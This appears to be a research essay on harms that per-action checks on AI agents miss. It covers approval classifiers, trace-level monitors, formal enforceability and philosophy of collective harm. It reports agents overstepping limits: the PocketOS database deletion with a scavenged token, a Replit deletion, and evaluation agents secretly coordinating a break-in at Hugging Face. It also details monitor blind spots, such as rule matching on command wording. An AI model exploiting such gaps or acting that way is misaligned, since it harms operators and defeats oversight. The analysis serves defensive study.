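# Harms that checks on single AI actions cannot catch

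## Checks on single actions and the harms they miss

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions through tools such as files, email, web services or code. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree, with systems having more of it the better they achieve complex goals in complex environments with little supervision. Coding agents, a familiar kind, edit files, run commands and change live services, so their mistakes can affect real databases.

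The usual safeguard is to check each action just before it takes effect, and either allow or block it. These checks prevent many accidents, but some serious harms involve no single action that a check should block. A series of permitted steps can lead to a result that nobody approved. Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. An agent's messages can change what people decide, and an organisation can slowly stop checking the work it has handed over.

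### One request, step by step

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent system into a model, an environment and a harness. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. The environment is whatever the agent works on, such as a folder, database or mailbox. The harness is the software between them. On each turn, it gives the model the task and the history so far, and the model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "write this text to that file". The harness checks the call, carries it out if the rules permit, and adds the result to the history. The trace of a run is the full ordered record of its actions and their results.

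A model cannot delete anything just by producing text, because the harness has to carry out the call. A per-action checkpoint is a person or program that sees one proposed action and allows or blocks it before the harness carries it out.

The simplest checkpoint is a human approval prompt. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a typical one. It displays the command `npm test`, a short description ("Run the test suite"), and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer yes, no, or yes to all later commands of the same form.

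Fixed rules can check each action without a person. Claude Code goes through its rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and applies the first one that matches. The harness enforces the rules, so nothing the model writes can change them. But the rules match the wording of a command, so a rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not catch `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

A checkpoint can also be a classifier, a second AI model that judges the proposed action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in detail, using a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user types "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel lines of work in a code project). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern that matches some of them, and proposes a command to delete those. The harness holds the command and sends it to the classifier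 with the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve the command, and the tools' output, because that can contain hostile instructions.

The classifier first gives a bare yes or no, leaning towards blocking. A second pass runs only if the first flags the command. It reasons at length over the same material, checking the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user authorised. Here it blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its call, with an instruction to look for a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness hands the matter to a person. The classifier reads earlier calls as background, but it decides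 only whether the current action may run.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer for its coding agent Codex checks an action only when the agent asks to go outside its sandbox, a closed-off area of the machine. The reviewer replaces the human who would otherwise approve these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

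### A harm that one block would have prevented

Checks on single actions work well when one bad step causes the harm. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on runs that share a context but differ in the action at the risky step. On two test suites, the guard cut the average attack success rate by 77.3% and lowered the agents' usefulness by 2.8 points. Anthropic made its classifier the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, inside the company, the classifier had stopped an agent from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and from deleting training jobs that occupied hundreds of GPUs.

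On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The agent then sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the data, with the instruction `volumeDelete` and the identifier of the storage volume that held both the database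 and its backups.

The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who came to collect their cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data days later. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes Crane conceding that it was a mistake to keep a production key on the company's computer.

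The `volumeDelete` request was a decisive action, meaning a single step that by itself causes or commits the serious harm, so blocking it prevents the harm. The danger was also clear from the request itself. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and Railway's documentation warned that the call "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". A Railway employee quotes that line in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another volume that vanished eleven days earlier. Anthropic's default block rules cover both destroying cloud data and scanning for usable credentials, so a classifier with those rules would have had two chances to intervene.

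Cursor's instructions to the model forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, but as Crane points out, such instructions are advisory, and nothing in the system enforced them. Railway has since made these deletions reversible. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers now have 48 hours to undo any deletion made through the programming interface, as they already had in the dashboard. The same call could now be undone within that time. Reversibility also matters in the guidance on agents from Singapore's regulator IMDA, which asks organisations to require human approval at significant points such as "high-stakes or irreversible actions".

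### Three ways for a harm to get through

Harm can still happen when a checkpoint is in place and working, sometimes because the checker sees a bad action and passes it by mistake. When Anthropic tried its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier let 17% through, about nine of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Such mistakes are a real problem, but they are not the subject here, and better judges make fewer of them. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting both the risk and the user's intention.

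A different failure occurs when the evidence lies outside what the checker sees. *SEAM* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screens, isolates this condition. Write *I* for the user's instruction and *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ for the screens the agent meets. Let harm(·) be true when someone reading that material with care would conclude that the action, if carried out, hurts the person whom the agent is serving. Every task then satisfies:

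harm(*I*) = false, and harm(*o*ᵢ) = false for every *i*, but harm(*I*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) = true.

Each task splits the harm into a fact about a person, a fact about an object and the link between the two, and no page contains more than one of these. In an invented example, one page mentions a nut allergy, another lists the ingredients of a cake, and a third shows that the cake is going to the person with the allergy. The decisive action is the final click on "confirm", but a checker has reason to block it only if it has also seen all the pages.

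Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions because it lacked context about the user's environment. Anthropic has since filled some of the gaps. The classifier now looks up whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, since the same command can be routine or a leak depending on where the code ends up. Anthropic can't fill every gap without a tradeoff, because withholding tool results protects the classifier from hostile text but also hides any fact that appears only on a page the agent has read.

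In the remaining harms, no single action is bad. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes an approval record with "forty-seven green lights" and no sign of where they lead. That description fits these harms, but Huang's opening case is a poor example of them. In it, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted 1,206 executive records, which was one bad step, as at PocketOS. The test scenarios in *Boiling the Frog* begin with harmless office edits and introduce a risky request later. Agents wrote an unsafe file in 44.4% of the scored cases, but a checkpoint could still refuse that edit. A better example is an assistant that shares calendar details one at a time, each within its permission, until the total exceeds what the user agreed to.

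### Sorting harms by the evidence that reveals them

When a check misses a harm because evidence is missing or because no single action is bad, it helps to ask what someone would have to look at to notice the harm.

The record of one run may be enough to reveal the harm. Adding up the calendar assistant's disclosures shows that it disclosed too much. A trace-level monitor, which judges the whole record of a run so far and not only the current action, can detect this.

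Other harms show up only in a comparison between runs or users. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run everything is the same except that the busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is fine on its own, but comparing them shows that the private reason affected the answer. Nine AI judges checked these runs one action at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked anything and the ninth blocked in 3 trials, close to its rate on a harmless control. When shown both runs together, eight judges flagged all 30 trials and the other flagged 17. All nine blocked an openly bad action every time, so general laxness does not explain the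 misses. The pair of runs is synthetic, however, and the paper's audit of a real agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no leaks in 80 trials.

Other harms can't be detected from the agents' records alone, no matter how many records are compared. If a thousand polite conversations shift what people believe, or a team loses the skill to check its own work, the change is in the people. Detecting it requires outcome measurement, which means measuring the people or institutions affected.

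The four routes from the opening spread across these kinds of evidence, and most fall under more than one.

| Route | Record of one run | Comparison between runs or users | Measurement outside the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation of permitted steps | Disclosures in one session exceed the agreed total | The steps are spread over several sessions | |
| Information gathering | One user collects all the pieces in one session | Several accounts each ask for one piece | |
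| Persuasion | A message contradicts what the agent read earlier | Similar users get different advice | Beliefs or choices shift after many ordinary conversations |
| Organisational change | | Reviewers refuse less and less over months | Staff can no longer do or check the work |

Researchers identified persuasion early as a harm that checks on single actions can miss. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is barred from taking an action but allowed to send email, so it emails a person and convinces them to take the action instead. The run's record may expose the email if it is deceptive, but if every sentence is true and the advice is merely bad for the reader, the agent may appear to have served the reader well.

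### Could a wise enough checker block them all?

The main objection to this argument is that an agent causes harm only through its actions. If the agent had done nothing, there would have been no harm, so there must be an action whose refusal would have prevented it. A checker with enough knowledge and judgement could find that action. On this view, if no single action seems bad, the checker is not good enough.

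For harms that one run's record reveals, the objection is largely right. Pandey and colleagues ran an agent on a calendar task in which separate disclosures could together exceed the user's consent. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60. With a guard that kept a running total and refused the action that would cross the limit, it never did, and that guard blocked none of the harmless control runs. There was therefore an action to block, but the same disclosure would have been acceptable as the first of the day, so the guard had to work as a trace-level monitor to detect the difference.

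Judgement does not help a checker that sees only one run when the harm shows only in a comparison with other runs. An honest assistant might also offer slot 11, and Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor of single runs that never raises a false alarm catches none of these violations. The checker could refuse every offer made after the assistant has read the private reasons, but it would then refuse the honest ones as well. False alarms are a problem because users who meet too many refusals tend to switch the checks off. Used alone, the first pass of Anthropic's classifier would block 8.5% of harmless actions in real traffic, against 0.4% for both passes together. It may be better to keep the private reasons away from the assistant.

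The objection is weakest for harms that only outcome measurement reveals. A checker would have to predict how a message will affect its reader, and how that effect will add to thousands of others from agents it cannot observe. Even with perfect predictions, it might find no single action to refuse, because stopping any one conversation would leave the total effect almost unchanged. Someone could still forbid the whole class of conversations or cap their number, but that would be a policy decision and would require evidence about the people the agents talk to.

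## Permitted steps that add up to a violation

Permitted steps can add up to a violation or a harm in three ways, and a checker needs different knowledge to notice each.

In a running total, each step adds a known amount to a sum that has a set limit. In the experiment by Pandey and colleagues, the assistant exceeded such a limit by sharing calendar details one at a time.

Some harms have a tipping point: nothing goes wrong until enough steps have been taken, and the last one sets off the harm. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) gives the example of a village that fishes a small lake. The fish replenish themselves as long as everyone keeps to a fixed catch, but if several dozen people each take one extra fish, the population crashes. The extra fish that triggers the crash is no different from the others.

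In a combination, different kinds of steps cause harm together. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to someone outside the company. Each step is ordinary office work, and counting the steps would not reveal the leak. People also misuse models this way, by splitting a forbidden task into parts that each look innocent.

The forms overlap, since a running total also reaches a tipping point when it passes its limit. But a program can check a spending limit because it is written down, while nobody in the village knows how many fish are too many.

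### Can there be a harm with no harmful act?

If an agent causes harm only through its actions, it seems at least one of those actions must be harmful. Philosophers have built cases to test that assumption. The best known is Derek Parfit's, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan 2021) restates the case with small changes.

Parfit begins with a thousand traditional torturers. Each presses a button that gives a different victim a thousand tiny electric shocks at once, for eight hours. Nobody could feel one of these shocks alone, but a thousand together are agony. Parfit then changes the buttons so that each one sends a single shock to each of the thousand victims. When all the torturers press their buttons, every victim suffers exactly as before, yet no torturer has done anything that any victim could feel. Parfit calls these people the harmless torturers.

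*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a case in which one person takes every step. In the 1994 reprint, a man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting, and he is paid $10,000 each time he does, but he may never turn it back. He can try out the settings before each decision, so he knows what lies ahead. Each week he has the same good reason to advance, but if he always does, he ends up rich and in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0. His position resembles that of a user who approves an agent's requests one at a time and has as good a reason to approve the five-hundredth as the first.

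In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky has the harmless torturer excuse himself by saying that the victim would have been in just as much pain without him. The full argument is as follows.

1. The victim cannot tell any setting from the one next to it.
2. If two settings feel the same, neither is worse for the victim, because what is bad about pain is how it feels.
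3. So no single step makes the victim worse off.
4. An act is wrong because of its effects only if it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. So no step is wrong.

The conclusion is hard to accept because the steps together are torture. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to give up premise 1, 2 or 4.

Parfit rejected premise 2. He believed that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, and that each torturer therefore inflicts a thousand unnoticeable harms that add up to a great deal of suffering. Many people find it hard to believe that pain can increase without being felt, so he offered them a way to reject premise 4 instead. On this view, an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

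Nefsky asks who belongs to the set of people who together cause the harm. A torturer whose step makes no difference can say that the others did the harm and that he was merely among them. Parfit also had doubts, and he considered a single torturer who adds one imperceptible shock to pain that is about to arise from natural causes. If that act is wrong too, as Parfit came to say in a later printing, then acting with other people can't be what makes the harmless torturers' acts wrong.

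McMahan agrees about the single torturer but thinks that adding up small harms misses something as well. In McMahan's version, the shocks are just perceptible, and a thousand people each shock a thousand victims, with no victim in common, so a million people feel a faint annoyance. Each shocker causes as much pain in total as a harmless torturer does, but the act seems much less bad because it doesn't contribute to anyone's agony. On McMahan's view, then, how wrong a small act is depends partly on the size of the harm it contributes to. That size depends on the other shocks, and the act itself looks the same in both cases.

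### Kagan's reply and Nefsky's objection

Kagan rejects premise 1. He is defending consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right, and he needs to explain how an act that seems to have no bad results can be wrong on that view.

Kagan begins with tipping points. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds. The expected harm is (1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered one bird per sale. If that suffering outweighs the pleasure of the meal, as he assumes, the customer should not buy the chicken, even though the purchase will probably make no difference.

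Kagan shows that blaming the 25th customer is a mistake, because whether a purchase makes a difference depends on how many people buy in total, not on the customer's place in the queue. If exactly 25 people buy chickens that day, any one of them could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people buy, the butcher orders two crates, and nobody could have prevented either by staying away, because 66 purchases lead to the same two crates.

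The torture machine seems different because each step appears to have no chance of making the pain worse, but Kagan argues that no such machine is possible. Suppose we ask the victim at every setting, "Are you in pain?" At setting 0 the answer is no. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, the answer would still have to be no at setting 1,000. But at 1,000 the victim is in agony and says yes, so at least one setting must feel different from the one before.

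The difference may be tiny. Kagan suggests that a victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. The victim might also notice the difference only when comparing each of two neighbouring settings with setting 0, and not when comparing them directly with each other. If some steps make the pain worse, the machine works like the butcher's counter, and every torturer risks taking one of those steps.

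In a reply published the same year, Nefsky objects that Kagan draws his conclusion too quickly. Kagan's argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough grains does. Neither "heap" nor "in pain" has a sharp boundary. The victim's answers must change somewhere along the dial, but a changed answer doesn't prove that that particular step changed how the victim feels. Similarly, Nefsky argues that there may be no exact number at which the fish population stops being able to replenish itself.

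The point about the fish is less convincing, because a critical number can exist even if it depends on weather and luck and nobody can find it out. The torture machine is harder to settle. *Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr, 2024) concludes that Nefsky exposes serious gaps in Kagan's argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false. According to Gunnemyr, the leading theories of vagueness all imply that a threshold exists somewhere. They don't imply that the victim can feel it, though, and if only felt differences matter, crossing an unfelt threshold does no harm that counts.

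Nefsky's own solution, in her dissertation *The Morality of Collective Harm*, is to reject the assumption that people help bring about an outcome only if they make a difference to it. On this view, a torturer can help cause the agony even if leaving him out would change nothing.

On both Kagan's and Nefsky's accounts, the reason to refuse an action lies outside the action under review. Kagan's argument gives some support to the view that a wise enough checker could stop every harm. Such a checker would refuse the purchase of a chicken because of its expected harm, without waiting for the one purchase that triggers the order. But to estimate that harm, it has to know that the butcher reorders in batches and that other people are buying. Similarly, it would have no reason to stop one torturer whose shock nobody will feel unless it knew about the other 999 torturers. And if Nefsky is right,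 there may be no particular step that it should have stopped.

### Steps that pass their own checks

Companies usually write their rules with exact numbers, which avoids the problem of vague boundaries. For example, a purchase breaks a $250 daily limit if it takes the day's total over $250. A check on that purchase can still miss the violation, because it may not have access to the day's total.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem for automated business processes. A compositional policy violation is a run in which every step satisfies the rule that applies to it, but the run as a whole breaks the rule that governs the process. The paper also proposes a detector, and three of its four authors give email addresses at RunCtrl, apparently a vendor of controls for AI agents. The authors constructed their examples and measured nothing, so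 the paper explains how such violations could happen but not how often they do.

The simplest of their four types is the cumulative sum violation. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 on an item without approval, and up to $250 a day in total. In one day, it makes three $90 purchases. A check on each purchase separately approves all three because each is under the item limit, but the third brings the day's total to $270, which is $20 over the daily limit. The third purchase is no different in itself from the first two, and cancelling any one of the three would have kept the total at $180.

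In threshold laundering, the system does check the total, but too early. An insurer requires a manager to review any applicant with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document shows $210,000. This is under the limit, so a gate (a step that checks a condition and decides where the case goes next) sends the application for an automatic quote. Then another document arrives with a further $75,000 claim from the same period, bringing the total to $285,000. The insurer still issues the quote without a manager's review, because the gate has already run and the step that reads the new document doesn't have the rule.

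"Laundering" suggests that someone was trying to evade the limit, but nobody in the example was. A software engineer might call the failure a stale check. Kurady and colleagues object to this description, because each component met its specification and the fault lies in how the components fit together. This may only mean that the bug is in the design of the process, but either way, the company would find no fault by inspecting the components one by one.

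Context collapse happens when a case passes through a series of summaries. In the paper's example, an insurance application contains five facts that matter to the decision, among them a pending lawsuit, a gap in earlier coverage and a large loss marked "under investigation". Each stage condenses the previous stage's summary, and one keeps the size of the loss, $180,000, but drops the words "under investigation". By the end, the human reviewer's file contains only one of the five facts, and the reviewer approves an application that would have been referred if the file had been complete. Yet every summary is faithful to the text it condenses, and the reviewer reads the file carefully. The paper cites Lee and colleagues, who found that a single round of compression cut the share of such qualifying facts from 25% to 9%.

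The last type, authority creep, concerns who gets to decide. The insurer requires any application with three or more material exceptions (significant departures from its guidelines) to go to a higher level. One component finds four possible exceptions: an expired certificate, a mismatched address, an unclassified past loss and a discrepancy in floor area. A second component corrects the address. A third matches the loss to a claim already on file and removes it as a duplicate. A fourth decides that the difference in floor area is too small to matter. The final gate counts only the expired certificate and does not escalate the application. Together, the components decided whether the application should go to a higher level, though none of them had the authority to do so.

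This example is weaker than it looks. Kurady and colleagues say that correcting a plain error is not authority creep, and that the violation arises only where a component chose between reasonable readings. If the two addresses were one property and the loss was a duplicate, the application never had four exceptions, and the gate was right not to escalate. The example works only if at least some of the removals were judgement calls that a senior person might have made differently. People can then disagree about whether a violation took place at all, which they can't in the example of the $270 of purchases.

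### Why the order changes who seems to blame

A simpler case has four exceptions and two components, one that merges duplicates and one that reclassifies exceptions as immaterial. Each removes one exception. The first to run lowers the count to three, which still requires escalation, and the second lowers it to two, which does not. Whichever component runs second therefore appears to have caused the violation. The order may depend only on how the software scheduled the work, and the components, the evidence and the outcome are the same either way. Kurady and colleagues call this the no-culprit property.

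The last step seems to be at fault because it takes the count over the limit, but the count would have stayed within the limit if either component had not used its exception. In that sense, the two components are equally responsible, like the 25 customers in Kagan's chicken example whose purchases together caused one order.

In the full example, three removals reduce the count from four to one. Undoing any one of them raises the count only to two, which is still too low to require escalation. So none of the three is a decisive action, and a checkpoint that blocked just one would not have led to escalation. This case resembles the day with 67 customers. The final gate could still have escalated the case, but only if it had received the original four exceptions as well as the count.

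Order matters more in the case of the $210,000 loss. If the $75,000 claim had arrived before the gate ran, the gate would have checked a total of $285,000 and sent the application to a manager, and there would have been no violation. With the two components, order affects only which one appears to be at fault.

According to Kurady and colleagues, step-level monitors cannot detect violations like these, however accurate they are. This is true mostly by definition, because they define such a monitor as one that has access only to the state at a single step. A check with a record of the day's spending, like the running-total guard in the calendar experiment, could refuse the third purchase. The information a check needs differs between the types of violation, and so does the repair. Even a complete record has limits, since nothing can recover evidence that an earlier step deleted, and a total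 is wrong if one customer appears under two names.

### How well monitors read whole runs

Giving a monitor the whole record helps only if the monitor can read it well. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict violations before they happened. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, five to ten times each, for a total of 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps.

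After each step, the monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It doesn't read the agent's text. Fixed rules turn these records into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Reading sensitive data and then irreversibly sending something over the network counts as a violation, so the monitor mainly checks for harmful combinations.

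The monitor then treats the run as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. A table, **P**, gives the chance of moving from each level to each other level in one step, estimated from 285 of the runs. The chance of reaching a violation within *h* steps from level *i* is the entry for *i* and "violated" in **P**ʰ, the product of *h* copies of the table. The authors estimated separate tables for different kinds of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level, "mild", had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In technical tasks, the chance was below 5% from every level.

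On the 72 runs held back for testing, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). An AI judge shown one step at a time caught 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms. When shown the three most recent actions, the judge caught 22 violations and raised 16 false alarms.

The tasks themselves explain much of the large apparent advantage of following the whole run over checking steps. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. Flagging every run in the two risky categories, regardless of what the agent did, would have caught about 97% of the violations across the full set, with false alarms on about 12% of the safe runs. That is as good as the monitor, which also knew the category of each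 task.

The comparison with the judge is also uneven, because the labels that decided which runs counted as violations came largely from the same kind of rules that the monitor used. Those rules detect that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the email contained any of it. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of the "violations" may have been summaries with the sensitive data properly removed. A judge that let such an email through was right, but was scored as having missed a violation.

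They also report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This follows from the model, in which the risk level never falls and there is no state for finishing the job. The agents in the experiment usually finished their technical tasks without committing a violation.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI judges on longer records, which average 24.0 steps. Of its 596 runs, 536 are synthetic and 60 reconstruct cases from audits of office agents. None involves an attacker. The researchers made risky runs by taking safe ones and adding one to three faulty steps, such as a payment sent without confirming the recipient. They kept only the synthetic runs that three human reviewers all accepted.

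The most accurate judge on the synthetic runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified 84.5% of them correctly, compared with 93.1% for trained people. Always answering "risky" would have scored 74.6%, because 400 of the 536 runs were risky. The model's scores imply that it missed 50 of the risky runs and wrongly flagged 33 of the 136 safe ones, nearly a quarter. None of the specialised guard models, used as supplied, did better than always answering "risky".

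The judges found it harder to say where a run had gone wrong. On a measure that penalizes both missed steps and wrongly flagged ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59 out of 100 and people scored 90, even though answers within three steps of the right one counted as correct. Wang and colleagues also cut risky runs off just after the first faulty step and mixed them with an equal number of unfinished safe runs. No judge classified more than about 67% of these correctly (guessing would give 50%), and most of the general-purpose models tended to call them safe. A monitor that has to prevent harm faces similar conditions because it must decide before the consequences appear. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

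Because of the planted steps, HINTBench also doesn't test cases where every step is acceptable on its own. A payment to an unconfirmed recipient is a bad step, and a well-informed check could refuse it. The results show how reliably models can read a long record, which a trace-level monitor needs to do, but they don't show how well a model would do when all the steps are acceptable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

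Gradual build-up is usually harder to separate from bad single steps in real incidents than in the constructed examples. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that many of them joined the attack.

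The coordination built up gradually. A checker that saw one agent read or post one message might have found little to refuse. Seeing the scale of the cooperation would have required comparing many agents' records, and in that respect the incident resembles accumulation.

But the break-in also included plainly unauthorised acts. A per-action checkpoint should block unauthorised entry into another company's systems, however long the preparation took and however many agents shared in it. A checkpoint that did so could have protected Hugging Face, though the agents would still have been free to coordinate.

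## What a monitor can and cannot enforce in principle

A monitor may miss a violation because it reads a long record badly, as many of the judges in HINTBench did. A better model might catch that violation. Other violations leave no evidence in the record, so no model could catch them by reading it. Computer scientists worked out much of the boundary between these two kinds of violation for ordinary software, long before AI agents existed. Their results also apply to agents because they depend only on what a monitor can observe and when it must decide.

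### Rules that a single run can break

An agent breaks the rule "never send a message after reading a file" the moment it sends something after a read, and nothing it does later can undo the breach. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. Whenever a run breaks it, some finite opening stretch of the run already shows the violation. In symbols, if *S* is the set of runs that obey the rule, every run outside *S* has a finite opening stretch *m* such that no run beginning with *m* is in *S*.

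"Safety" is a technical term here, and whether a rule is a safety property does not depend on whether it protects people.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, gives an example of a rule that is not a safety property: a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Even after a thousand steps, the confirmation could still come next, so no finite stretch of a run proves that the rule has been broken. But if the confirmation must come within ten steps of the payment, a monitor can detect a violation at the tenth step.

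In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it just before a violation. The monitor sees every step so far, but not future steps or other runs the program might have produced. It is therefore a trace-level monitor with the power to block. Schneider showed that it can enforce only safety properties.

1. The monitor judges each run separately, so its rule must be a test that a run passes or fails regardless of what happens in other runs.
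2. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a bad stretch through in the hope that later steps will make up for it. Once a stretch fails the test, every continuation of it fails too.
3. The monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps, so every run that fails must contain a finite stretch that already fails.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties.

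The monitor for the file rule needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second the first time the agent reads a file, and from then on refuses every attempt to send a message. A checkpoint that sees only the proposed message can't enforce this rule, because reading files and sending messages are each permitted on their own. The $250 daily spending limit works the same way, with a running total in place of the two states. So does the insurer's $250,000 threshold for past losses, provided the monitor rechecks the total when a new document arrives.

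A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. One example is that nobody should have to wait more than a minute for a shared resource. A violation would show in a finite stretch of the record, but the monitor can't prevent it, because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program. Blocking also does little against omissions. In another of Schneider's examples, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

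When a monitor cannot enforce a rule exactly, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one. For example, a monitor that blocks all payments ensures that no unconfirmed payment goes through. But it also blocks every payment that someone would have confirmed, and in the extreme case a monitor can satisfy its rule by never letting the program run.

### Rules about sets of runs

Rules about secrecy often concern more than one run. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined one of the best known, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To test this, take any sequence of commands *w*, delete the first group's commands, and run the rest. The second group's view must be the same:

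view(*w*) = view(*w* without the first group's commands), for every *w*.

For example, suppose that a file does not exist at the start, and that Alice's commands for creating, changing and deleting it must not interfere with Bob. The system must then always report to Bob that the file does not exist, whatever Alice has done. A single message to the contrary would reveal the leak. The evidence is often less clear. If one of Bob's requests takes four seconds, the record doesn't show whether it would have taken two seconds without Alice's commands. Finding out requires a second run without those commands to compare with the first.

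Goguen and Meseguer expressly set aside a neighbouring problem, in which someone works out a secret from facts that they were allowed to see.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named the general class of rules that includes noninterference. A rule about single runs allows some runs and forbids others, and a system obeys it if all its runs are allowed. A hyperproperty allows or forbids whole sets of runs, so whether a system obeys it depends on all its runs together. For example, a rule might require the average response time over all runs to be at most one second. A three-second response is acceptable if the others are quick enough, so nobody can judge that run by itself.

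Blocking can never make a system break a rule about single runs that it used to obey, but it can make a system break a hyperproperty. Suppose a program can print 0, print 1 or print a secret bit. It obeys the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is. If a monitor blocks the first two options, the program always prints the secret and breaks the rule, even though every remaining run was possible before.

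Some hyperproperties are almost as easy to handle as safety properties. Any violation of a *k*-safety hyperproperty can be shown with at most *k* finite runs. Suppose a system splits a secret into three shares, hands out one share in each run, and all three are needed to reconstruct the secret. The rule that the system must never hand out all three shares is a 3-safety hyperproperty, and no two of these runs can break it.

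Clarkson and Schneider proved that a *k*-safety rule becomes an ordinary safety property of a larger system made of *k* copies of the original running side by side. With two copies, for instance, each step of the combined run is a pair of steps, and any violation shows up within a finite number of pairs. Comparing runs can therefore catch violations that a monitor of single runs misses. This method doesn't work for the rule about average response time, which isn't *k*-safety for any *k*, because however slow the responses so far, enough quick ones could still bring the average down.

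### The scheduling assistant

Pandey and colleagues applied these ideas to AI agents. Their scheduling assistant may not reveal why a slot is busy, yet it offers slot 11 instead of slot 10 when the hidden reason is a confidential interview. Their rule against this uses the following terms for a run *t*:

- low(*t*) is the declared purpose and any other input that need not stay secret.
- hi(*t*) is the sensitive context that the agent may read, here the full calendar.
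- obs(*t*) is what the agent discloses.
- *D* picks out the part of the context on which the disclosure may depend, here which slots are free.
- α picks out the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient.

A set of runs *S* satisfies the purpose condition if, for every *t* and *t*′ in *S*:

low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)) ⇒ α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

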